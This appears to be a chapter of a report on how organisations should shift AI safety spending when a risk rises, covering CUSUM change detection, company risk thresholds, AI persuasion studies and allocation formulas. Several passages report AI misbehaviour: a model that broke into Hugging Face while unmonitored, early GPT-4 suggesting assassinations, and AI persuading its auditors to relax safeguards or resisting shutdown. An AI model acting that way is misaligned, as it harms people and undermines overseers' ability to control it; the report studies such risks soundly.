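A CUSUM chart keeps a running total. Each month it adds the number of incidents and subtracts 2.885. If the total falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero so that a long quiet spell doesn't delay detection of a later rise. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, 4 in this example.

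| Month | Incidents | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2.885 = −0.885 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.885 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.115 + 1 − 2.885 = −1.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.885 | 1.115 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.115 + 5 − 2.885 | 3.23 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.23 + 4 − 2.885 | 4.345 |

The rate doubled at the start of month four, so the alarm comes in the third month at the higher level.

The reference value is the monthly count that is equally likely at either rate. If incidents happen independently, a month with x incidents is 2^x × e^−2 times as likely at a rate of 4 as at a rate of 2, and that ratio equals 1 when x is 2.885. A total of S therefore means the counts since the total was last zero are 2^S times as likely at the higher rate. A limit of 4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, and the counts of 4, 5 and 4 have a ratio of about 20. False alarms still happen because the company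 checks every month, and each check is another chance for one.

The table below gives the average results for three limits, assuming independent incidents and a total of zero when the rate doubles.

| Limit | Alarm in the example | Average delay after a real doubling | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Month five | 3.3 months | About 3 years |
| 4 | Month six | 4.2 months | About 7 years |
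| 5 | After month six | 5.2 months | About 15 years |

In this range, raising the limit by one adds about a month of delay and roughly doubles the time between false alarms. The right choice depends on how harmful a late response would be compared with an unnecessary one. A company could also use two limits, for example starting an investigation at 3 and moving staff at 5. False alarms become more frequent as the company watches more totals. With a limit of 4 and five unrelated harm classes, it should expect a false alarm in one of them about every 17 months.

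The test detects large jumps quickly but is poor at detecting small ones. Seven incidents in one month would set it off even if the total started at zero. If the rate rose from 2 to 2.5 incidents a month, the average month would still be below the reference value, and the total would keep falling back to zero.

Better reporting alone can set off the alarm, because incident counts depend on how hard people look. If the true rate stays at 4 incidents a month, but reviewers used to find half of them and new software finds them all, the recorded rate doubles from 2 to 4. The alarm then comes after about 4.2 months on average, just as it would if the danger had doubled.

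The company can correct for this by changing the baseline when the monitoring changes. If reviewers go from finding 50% of incidents to finding 75%, the company should expect to find 3 a month if the danger hasn't changed and 6 if it has doubled, so the new reference value is 3 ÷ ln 2 = 4.328. It can check the new baseline by searching some old records with the new software.

The month an incident is counted in also matters. Counting Anthropic's January incident in August, when the company found it, would have made August look worse than it was. Counting it in January is more accurate, but then the latest months will always look safer than they were, because some of their incidents are still undiscovered. If one set-up mistake leads to five break-ins, they share a single cause, so counting them as five incidents would break the assumption that incidents are independent.

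To reallocate, a company also needs to know when a risk has fallen. It can run the cumulative sum test in reverse, starting from the higher rate, by adding 2.885 each month and subtracting the count. But the test doesn't work for a pandemic or an AI takeover, which nobody can count month by month. For those, people have to use less direct evidence, and usually their own judgement.

### How people judge a shift without a rule

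Massey and Wu (2005) argue in *Detecting Regime Shifts* that judgement goes wrong in a fairly predictable way. They start with two business examples, which they warn should be treated with caution. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to X-ray-based manufacturing and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the expected industry change never came. Schwinn, the American bicycle maker, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its dominance of the market.

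Massey and Wu studied the problem in a controlled experiment in which a computer drew coloured balls. It began with a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Participants knew the mix in each bin and the chance of a switch. They saw one ball at a time and had to judge whether the switch had happened.

Because participants had all the relevant information, Massey and Wu could calculate the correct answer, which varies a great deal between settings. Suppose the first ball is blue. If one bin is 60% red and the other 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2%, the probability that the switch has happened is only 3%. If the bins are 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%, the probability is 69%. Massey and Wu predicted that people would focus too much on the ball and too little on the setting, a bias they call system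 neglect.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago judged sequences of ten balls in 12 settings. In the setting with the clearest signals and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23.1 percentage points but raised it by 11.6. In the setting with the noisiest signals and the rarest switches, it should have raised the estimate by 5.6 points but raised it by 2.2. Participants reacted too little in 11 of the 12 settings, including these two. As system neglect predicts, the shortfall was much larger where the signals were clear and switches were common.

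A second experiment, with 32 students, ruled out random error as the explanation. Massey and Wu chose the sequences so that the correct final answer was nearly the same in every setting. For example, the correct estimate was 41% both for three reds followed by three blues in a noisy, stable setting and for two blues scattered among four reds in a clear, unstable one. Participants tended to overestimate in settings like the first and underestimate in settings like the second, and 29 of the 32 showed this pattern in most comparisons.

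The third experiment is closest to a real decision, because 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents each time they were right. They should have switched to predicting blue once the balls were more likely than not to be coming from the blue bin. They switched when that probability was only 11% on average in the noisiest and most stable setting, but waited until it was 90% in the clearest and most unstable one. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

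So people do overreact to noisy signals in stable settings and underreact to clear signals in unstable ones, but only the contrast between the settings appears in all three experiments. Whether people react too much or too little overall depends on the task. Practice doesn't seem to eliminate the bias. In the first experiment it was worst in the first few rounds but never went away. In preliminary follow-up work, Wu and Massey kept participants in one setting and found only slight improvement, and not in every condition. In 2011, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen studied system neglect in demand forecasting, a task closer to a manager's job.

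If the bias carries over to AI safety, the most likely mistake on cyber risk in 2026 was reacting too slowly, because hacking ability was changing fast and a result such as 12 successes in 12 runs on a hard cyber range is a fairly clear signal. People are more likely to react too soon to a single alarming anecdote about a risk that changes slowly.

This extrapolates from experiments with students and coloured balls. Managers don't know how often AI risks shift or how reliable each indicator is, and they have interests of their own. Massey and Wu suggest that people with a stake in the old situation may be slower to accept that it has changed, which could affect how a biosecurity team assesses evidence that cyber risk matters more.

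They advise spending more effort on understanding the setting, meaning how reliable the signals are and how often real change happens. Using the cumulative sum test involves part of this work, because the organisation has to write down the baseline and the level it fears. The test doesn't account for how often shifts happen, so the organisation has to allow for that when it chooses the limit, which should be lower if real shifts are common.

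### Written thresholds

Setting a threshold in advance lets people debate when to act before anyone knows which team will gain from the answer. This means writing down which harm classes to watch and what level of capability in each one calls for action.

On the choice of classes, OpenAI defines its five criteria for tracking a capability in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*:

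- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
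- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can prevent it once it is under way.

These criteria are strict, and a class of harm that narrowly fails one could still be dangerous. OpenAI therefore has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. It moved nuclear and radiological threats there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The list also includes a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. This is a useful compromise because OpenAI can keep studying a risk without testing for it at every launch.

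Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold still takes judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests with scores set in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. Company leaders make the final decision. OpenAI may also treat a model as having crossed the threshold because it can't rule that out, as its early ratings in biology and cyber showed.

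Like a low limit in the cumulative sum test, that precaution shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. It makes sense for safeguards, which have to be ready before the danger is certain. But it makes the ratings less useful for dividing a budget, because a High rating may mean that the risk has grown, or only that the tests are no longer hard enough to rule it out.

In its roadmap, Anthropic ties its protections to descriptions of what a model could help people do. It applies a set of protections called ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. The next threshold is a model that could significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic would then extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses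 of its models, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers.

For automated research, the roadmap gives a level of capability, the date by which it might arrive, and the Anthropic goals that should be complete by then. This is more useful for planning than a threshold that only triggers a response afterwards, because it gives staff a reason to start early. But the same part of the roadmap has no comparable trigger for cyber misuse, the class of harm that rose fastest in 2026. Cyber attacks appear under a separate goal, which is to build a system by January 2027 that investigates them automatically.

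OpenAI had set a threshold for action before it finished planning its response. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update its safety framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and described the extra safeguards in the same announcement.

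OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post from 18 November, describes other changes, including a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. These may be the main changes in the new framework. Until the new text appears, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria for tracking a harm class will also change.

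The events of that summer also exposed a weakness in using capability to decide which models to monitor. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that monitors only the models it already thinks are dangerous won't collect the evidence that would correct an underestimate. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all trial-and-error training of its more capable models. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed.

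OpenAI's latest proposal is a set of industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that Pachocki concedes the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A general measure of ability also can't show whether biology, cyber or loss of control has become more dangerous. A company might use it to decide when to spend more on safety, but would need other tests to decide how to divide the money.

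### Persuasion, a harm class that OpenAI dropped

Written criteria are most valuable when they settle awkward cases, such as persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. It did so because it believed that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and judged that the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI did not put persuasion on the list of Research Categories either. It kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, continued to investigate influence operations, and left the rest to its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Such rules can restrain OpenAI's own models, but they do not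 measure whether the risk has grown.

The law brought harmful manipulation back in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists it alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels, because it says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

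Since then the evidence about capability has become much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, messaged an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

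The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. They could win bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied its answers reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

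The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also very bad at noticing false claims.

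A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Anyone who decided in June would have seen only the larger numbers.

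How does this evidence fare against OpenAI's five criteria?

The shift most clearly passes the "net new" test. In 2021, a campaign that wanted thousands of expert conversations had to hire experts for thousands of hours. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation costs about £23 in pay. An AI system can hold many conversations at once, and on this evidence each would be more persuasive.

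Persuasion only partly meets OpenAI's "measurable" criterion. Researchers can now measure it with large, repeatable experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises several such studies, which agree fairly well that facts persuade but disagree on how much it helps to tailor a message to the individual. But the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and measuring changes of opinion in a paid survey falls well short of that. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and that few people outside a study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine.

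The "plausible" and "severe" criteria are harder to meet together. It is easy to describe how persuasive AI could lead to scams or a manipulated election. A path to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage needs more steps, and these experiments provide no evidence for them. OpenAI's definition also counts only deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a stolen election would not qualify unless it led to one of these. People who think damage to democracy is severe in itself should object to the definition, because no experiment on persuasion could change what it counts.

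The last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", depends on timing. A change of opinion that mostly reverses is neither. But a vote or a bank transfer remains after the opinion behind it has faded, so a burst of persuasion in the last week of an election could do lasting harm even if it changed opinions only briefly.

Persuasion therefore still fails OpenAI's test for tracking, mainly on severity, so the company was consistent in not tracking it. Leaving it off the research list as well is much harder to defend. That list is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm or weaken the defences against other risks, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. This would make persuasion part of the loss-of-control risk, even if it never changed an election result.

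A company that drops a harm class should also write down what evidence would lead it to add the class back. For persuasion, one condition could be an AI campaign outside a paid study that measurably changes how people vote or spend. Another could be a controlled test in which a model persuades trained staff to relax a safeguard. OpenAI could run the second test itself, and having a small team repeat it once or twice a year would cost far less than tracking persuasion at every launch.

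## Working out the new target allocation

Once an organisation accepts that a risk has shifted, it has to work out how much investment to move. That depends on how much the risk has grown, what more money would achieve in each harm class, and what everyone else is about to spend.

### Recording present spending

The first step is to record where investment goes now. The record should cover staff, compute and senior managers' hours as well as money, because a biosecurity team with a generous budget but no compute can't run its tests.

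Work that addresses more than one risk is awkward to count. Suppose a company divides 100 units of investment into 20 for biology alone, 15 for cyber alone, 25 for loss of control alone, and 40 for shared work such as protecting model weights. It could report this in three ways.

| Way of counting | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work in full under every class | 60 | 55 | 65 | – | 180 |
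| Shared work divided equally | 33.3 | 28.3 | 38.3 | – | 100 |
| Shared work on its own line | 20 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

Giving shared work its own line works better than counting it in full under every class or dividing it equally among them, as long as the record notes which classes each project helps and roughly how much. Counting it in full makes each class look well funded, but the total comes to 180 when the company has only 100. Dividing it equally gets the total right, but the split is arbitrary, and a manager could appear to increase biology spending just by changing it.

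A project can also reduce one class of harm and increase another. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) explains that alignment work usually reduces both misalignment and misuse, because a model that does what its developer intends is less likely to pursue goals nobody wants and more likely to refuse a user who asks for help with a weapon. But the paper also gives a counterexample, in which training a model to follow instructions better made it easier to misuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and trained it to avoid harm afterwards. When a tester of the early version role-played as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field, by name.

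The record should also include an estimate of what would happen without the organisation's money. Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have a commercial reason to make their models do what people want. A government or foundation that pays for such work may only replace what a company would have done anyway. If a foundation spends 10 units on a project and the company then cuts its own spending by 8, the foundation has added only 2.

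### Following marginal risk reduction

A large risk should get more money only if the money would reduce it. Suppose spending one more unit on cyber would reduce total risk by 0.05, while taking a unit away from biology would raise it by 0.02. Moving that unit from biology to cyber would reduce total risk by 0.03. The organisation should keep moving units until the two figures are equal, because after that no further move would reduce total risk.

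Turning this into an allocation requires an assumption about how quickly the benefits of spending diminish. A simple one is that class i carries a risk of

r_i × exp(−k × x_i)

where r_i is the risk with no investment, x_i is the investment in that class, and k measures how effective the work is. Each unit then removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If k is 0.05, that fraction is 4.9%. The first unit spent on a risk of 4 removes 0.195, but after 40 units the next one removes only 0.026.

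The marginal risk reduction in class i is k × r_i × exp(−k × x_i). Setting this equal across n classes, and making the investments add up to the budget B, gives

x_i = B/n + (1/k) × (ln r_i − average of ln r)

Each class of harm starts with an equal share of the budget, then gains or loses funding depending on whether its risk is above or below the average on a logarithmic scale.

None of the numbers in the following example are estimates of real risks. The budget is 100, k is 0.05, and the starting risks are 4 for biology, 2 for cyber and 4 for loss of control. Cyber risk then triples to 6.

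| Situation | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Total remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 38.0 | 24.1 | 38.0 | 1.80 |
| Cyber triples, nobody moves | 38.0 | 24.1 | 38.0 | 3.00 |
| Cyber triples, best new division | 30.6 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 2.59 |

A threefold rise in cyber risk justifies raising cyber investment by about 60%, from 24.1 to 38.7 units. This reallocation reverses only about a third of the resulting increase in total risk. To bring total risk back to 1.80, the organisation would need another 22 units of budget, all for cyber.

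Only the ratios between the risks affect the division. If all three risks doubled, the best division would stay the same, although there would be a stronger case for a bigger budget. The amount moved depends heavily on k. The tripling moves about 15 units to cyber when k is 0.05 but about 29 when k is 0.025, because the benefits of spending then diminish more slowly. If the formula gives a class a negative amount, that class should get nothing, and the organisation should redo the calculation for the others.

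In this example, dividing the money in proportion to risk works almost as well as the best allocation. The shares would be 28.6, 42.9 and 28.6, and the remaining risk would be 2.62, only 1% worse than the best result. This depends on the money being equally effective in every class and on nobody else spending any.

### When other people are spending too

Suppose other investors respond to the same news by putting 25 units into cyber. If their work is as effective as this investor's and doesn't duplicate it, it reduces the cyber risk this investor faces from 6 to 1.72. The investor's best split of its own 100 units is then 39.0 for biology, 22.1 for cyber and 39.0 for loss of control. It should invest less in cyber than it did before the shift, even though the shift tripled cyber risk.

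In this example, the investor should withdraw two-thirds of a unit from cyber for each unit that others add. At 22 units of outside money, the outside spending cancels out the tripling, so the investor should keep its original division. Above 58 units, it should spend nothing on cyber. An investor that divided its money in proportion to risk and ignored the 25 units would leave 24% more risk than necessary.

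Relying on other people's plans is dangerous, though. If the investor cuts cyber to 22.1 and the 25 units never arrive, the remaining risk is 3.13, higher than if it had ignored the shift.

| This investor's plan | The 25 units arrive | The 25 units don't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Count on them (22.1 to cyber) | 1.71 | 3.13 |
| Ignore them (38.7 to cyber) | 1.98 | 2.59 |

Counting on money that doesn't come is about twice as bad as ignoring money that does. Between these two plans, the investor should count on the money only if it is at least two-thirds sure the money will come. If it has real doubts, a plan in between would do better than either.

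If four foundations each expect the other three to fund work on cyber risk, none of them may do it, and if all four react to the same headline, they may move far too much money. They can avoid both errors by telling each other what they have committed, with dates, and by separating firm commitments from grants they only hope to make.

Some classes of harm are also more likely than others to attract outside money. Businesses already pay to protect themselves from hackers, so a rise in cyber risk should attract some commercial spending without help from foundations. Protection against an engineered pandemic is much harder to sell, because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it.

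### How tractability changes the answer

A tractable risk is one that money can readily reduce, and a higher k in the formula means a more tractable risk. If each class has its own k_i, the rule is still to make marginal risk reduction equal across classes, but the short formula no longer applies. The table below varies k only for cyber. It keeps k at 0.05 for biology and loss of control, with cyber risk at the higher value of 6 and no spending by others.

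| k for cyber | Best cyber investment, budget of 100 | Best cyber investment, budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28.8 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 38.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.025 | 44.2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 37.0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 10, cyber gets everything if the work there is twice as effective as elsewhere and nothing if it is half as effective, as most people would expect. But with a budget of 100, making cyber work more effective reduces its share from 38.7 to 28.8, because the organisation can deal with most of the risk cheaply and spend the remaining money elsewhere. Making the work half as effective raises the share to 44.2, because the risk is still large and the organisation can afford to keep working on it. The share falls towards zero only when cyber work becomes very ineffective.

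Funding the most tractable problem makes sense for the first money into a neglected field, but it can be a mistake for a large funder that has already paid for the easy work. The funder needs to know what additional money would achieve, because a class of harm where earlier work succeeded may have few cheap successes left.

### What the formula omits

The formula doesn't cover shared work, but a small extension shows when to fund it. In the three-class example, k is the same for every class, so the best division leaves each class with the same remaining risk. A unit of dedicated work reduces one of those risks, while a unit of shared work reduces all three. Shared work is therefore better if it is more than a third as effective in each class as dedicated work. Protecting model weights could plausibly meet that threshold. A project that helps only two of the classes would have to be more than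 half as effective in each.

Lead times matter too. Suppose a danger will last three years. A filter that takes six months to build will protect people for two and a half years, but a screening system that takes two years will protect them for only one. For the same cost, the slower project has to reduce the yearly risk two and a half times as much to be worth choosing. A smaller risk with a quick remedy can therefore take priority over a larger one whose remedy would arrive too late.

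Some safety work will become cheaper as AI improves, and testing biological filters at Anthropic already has. If a task will cost a tenth as much next year, and the danger won't arrive before then, the organisation should usually wait and spend the money on work that people must do now. Waiting is riskier for work on loss of control, because the AI that would do it cheaply may be one that nobody yet has good reason to trust.

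Organisations also differ in what they can do. Only an AI company can change how it trains its own models, and a foundation can't work on classified weapons problems just by spending more. Suppose the best division for the whole field puts 31 units into loss of control, but 25 of those are for work that only AI companies can do. Foundations then have about 6 units of useful work to fund there. One target for the whole field can therefore imply very different targets for the organisations within it.

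The formula also assumes that safety investment never makes things worse. Guest and colleagues describe four ways in which alignment work could:

- It could speed up the development of more capable AI by more than it improves the safeguards.
- It could give people a false sense of security, so that they skip other precautions.
- It could make a system safe enough for a company to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society.
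- It could make a system more obedient to someone who intends to misuse it.

They expect funders can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to remain very valuable overall. But a funder comparing two projects should estimate the harm each might do and subtract it from the benefit.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

An organisation cannot always avoid this calculation by assessing each risk separately and funding every defence whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this method can give the wrong answer when the costs are large compared with the whole economy.

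Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the future date. To measure welfare, Martin and Pindyck use a formula in which a loss hurts more when people are already poor:

Welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later)

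| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one and each project costs 35%. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so any further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the second catastrophe is then worth only a third of what they have left, less than the 35% it costs.

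In their full model, catastrophes strike at random and can happen more than once. Martin and Pindyck convert the benefit and cost of each project into proportional changes in welfare, B and K, and find that benefits add while costs multiply. Society should choose the set of projects that maximises

(1 + sum of the B values) ÷ (product of the (1 + K) values)

A society that is already preventing catastrophe 1 should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if the second project's benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, is greater than 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the benefit of preventing the first. In one of the paper's examples, people would give up 60% of consumption to prevent the first catastrophe and 20% to prevent the second, and prevention costs 20% and 10% of consumption. With fairly strong aversion to risk, B₁ is 5.25, so the second project needs a ratio above 6.25. Its ratio is about 2.4, so society should not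 prevent the second catastrophe, even though people would give up twice what preventing it costs.

Many small projects can together create the same problem. If preventing each of a large number of catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them, or 6 if it is more risk-averse. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the rest doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing one has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best plan is to prevent the other two instead.

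A company's or foundation's AI safety budget is far too small to make the world noticeably poorer, so the multiplying costs hardly matter to it. They would matter for drastic measures, such as halting advanced AI development for years or replacing most of the world's insecure software. A government considering several such measures should compare packages of them, because each could be worthwhile alone even if the full set costs too much.

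Their model also implies that, under their usual assumptions, the threat of a second catastrophe makes preventing the first more valuable, because people who may become poor have more to lose. If nobody would survive the second catastrophe, its threat makes preventing the first less valuable. Suppose loss of control has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and better biosecurity would independently reduce the chance of a fatal pandemic from 10% to 5%. The biosecurity work raises humanity's chance of survival by 4 percentage points instead of 5, because in a fifth of cases loss of control would kill everyone anyway. The correction is small here, but it would be large for someone who thinks loss of control is very likely.

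### Attackers who change their methods

If better security stops one kind of attack, people who misuse AI may try another, and the benefit of the defence is then smaller than it appears. Terrorism researchers have studied this problem for decades.

Enders and Sandler's influential 1993 paper *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to evaluate six policies, including the metal detectors that airports began installing in January 1973. The method estimates a policy's effects on several types of attack together, so it can detect a fall in one type and a rise in another. According to the paper, metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings.

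A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, summarised on the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions website, pooled this and four other studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period (usually three months). The net change was not statistically significant.

The pooled figures mix different kinds of event, from kidnappings to bombings, and several of the studies share authors and data. The figures therefore do not establish that every prevented hijacking caused one other attack. CrimeSolutions also warns that the results may not apply to modern airports, since four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988.

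The replacement attack can be worse than the original. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) notes that 1970s kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings did. When the United States strengthened its embassies, attacks inside the grounds fell and attacks on diplomats outside them rose. Attackers also learned to get past defences. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers used plastic guns or threatened to light bottles of supposedly flammable liquid.

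Other researchers think substitution is less common than this suggests. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, argue that it is far from inevitable and that protecting one target is often followed by fewer attacks on others. When they examined groups that had attacked aircraft before metal detectors were introduced, they found both effects. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found no support for the idea that tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. An organisation should therefore estimate substitution separately for each harm.

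A simple adjustment is

Net benefit = harm prevented × (1 − share of attackers who switch × relative harm of the new attack)

If a defence prevents 100 units of harm and 40% of the blocked attackers switch to attacks that are half as damaging, the net benefit is 80 units. If 60% instead switch to attacks that are twice as damaging, total harm rises by 20 units.

Substitution is most plausible for AI harms caused by criminals who want money. If a company blocks them, they can use another company's model, download one, or switch from hacking to using AI for fraud. A filter on one company's model may therefore move much of the harm elsewhere, especially when freely available models are only a few months behind it.

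Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people is unlikely to switch to ransomware, but might use explosives if a biological attack proves too difficult. Most attacks with explosives would kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so biological defences would keep most of their value even if every blocked attacker switched to explosives.

Loss of control involves a different kind of substitution, in which an AI agent that can't reach its goal by one route may try another, so blocking a single website or tool may achieve little. But better biological filters wouldn't make agents more likely to escape, and most slow social harms have no attacker who could switch.

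The type of defence also matters. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler distinguish defensive measures, which protect a target, from proactive ones, which weaken the attackers themselves. By analogy, banning a criminal group's accounts protects one AI company, while helping the police to break up the group protects everyone it might have attacked. Each organisation is therefore tempted to leave proactive work to the others, which makes it a good candidate for joint funding.

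### When the inputs are guesses

A fair objection is that this calculation uses made-up numbers. Nobody knows whether cyber risk has doubled or tripled, and nobody has measured k for any of the three classes. An answer such as 38.7 is only as good as the guesses behind it, even though it looks like a finding. A team that wants more money can also choose inputs that favour it, and the formula will make its preference look impartial.

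The available evidence can't solve this problem. Suppose biological risk in the example scaled with AI's effect on novices in the randomised biology trial, while cyber stayed at 6 and loss of control at 4. The trial's margin of error alone would then put the best investment in biology anywhere from 12 to 43 units out of 100. Redwood Research's guesses for loss of control vary even more widely, depending on how far AI has automated research. These estimates show how much the allocation depends on the assumptions, but a budget committee can't use any one of them to settle a disagreement.

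The organisation can still work out how much worse a bad guess would make its allocation. Suppose the true cyber risk is 6, but it divides its 100 units using a different figure.

| Cyber risk the organisation assumes | Cyber investment | Total remaining risk | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 4.82 | 86% worse |
| 3 | 29.5 | 2.75 | 6% worse |
| 6 (correct) | 38.7 | 2.59 | – |
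| 12 | 48.0 | 2.72 | 5% worse |
| 60 | 69.4 | 3.91 | 51% worse |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction raises the remaining risk only slightly, but one that is wrong by a factor of ten raises it a lot. The table also partly supports the critic. If the organisation ignored the formula and gave each class a third of the money, the remaining risk would be 2.64, which is only 2% above the best result and lower than if it used the formula with a guess that is wrong by a factor of two.

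An equal split does well here because the three risks, 4, 6 and 4, are similar. If cyber risk were 40, an equal split would leave 86% more risk than the best division, while using the formula with a guess of 20 or 80 would leave only 5% or 6% more. Guesses are therefore worth using when the differences between the classes are larger than the likely errors. When the differences are smaller, an equal split is acceptable, and the organisation should spend its time finding good projects within each class.

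An organisation can also ask for relative judgements, which are often easier to make than absolute ones. An expert who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack may still be confident that the danger has at least doubled in a year, or that the next two engineers would achieve more on agent monitoring than on biological filters. The formula needs only the ratios between the risks, so an error that inflates them all by the same factor doesn't change the result.

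The best way to avoid false precision is to run the calculation many times with different inputs, including those that critics prefer. If nearly all the runs give cyber more than it has now, the organisation can be fairly confident that cyber should get more, while treating the exact figure as unknown. If the direction varies between runs, it should find out which input is responsible. In the three-class example, a doubling of cyber risk justifies more cyber investment unless others add more than 14 units, and a tripling does so unless they add more than 22. A few phone calls to other funders might show how much they plan to add, with less work than another year of risk modelling.

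## What it costs to move people, money and attention

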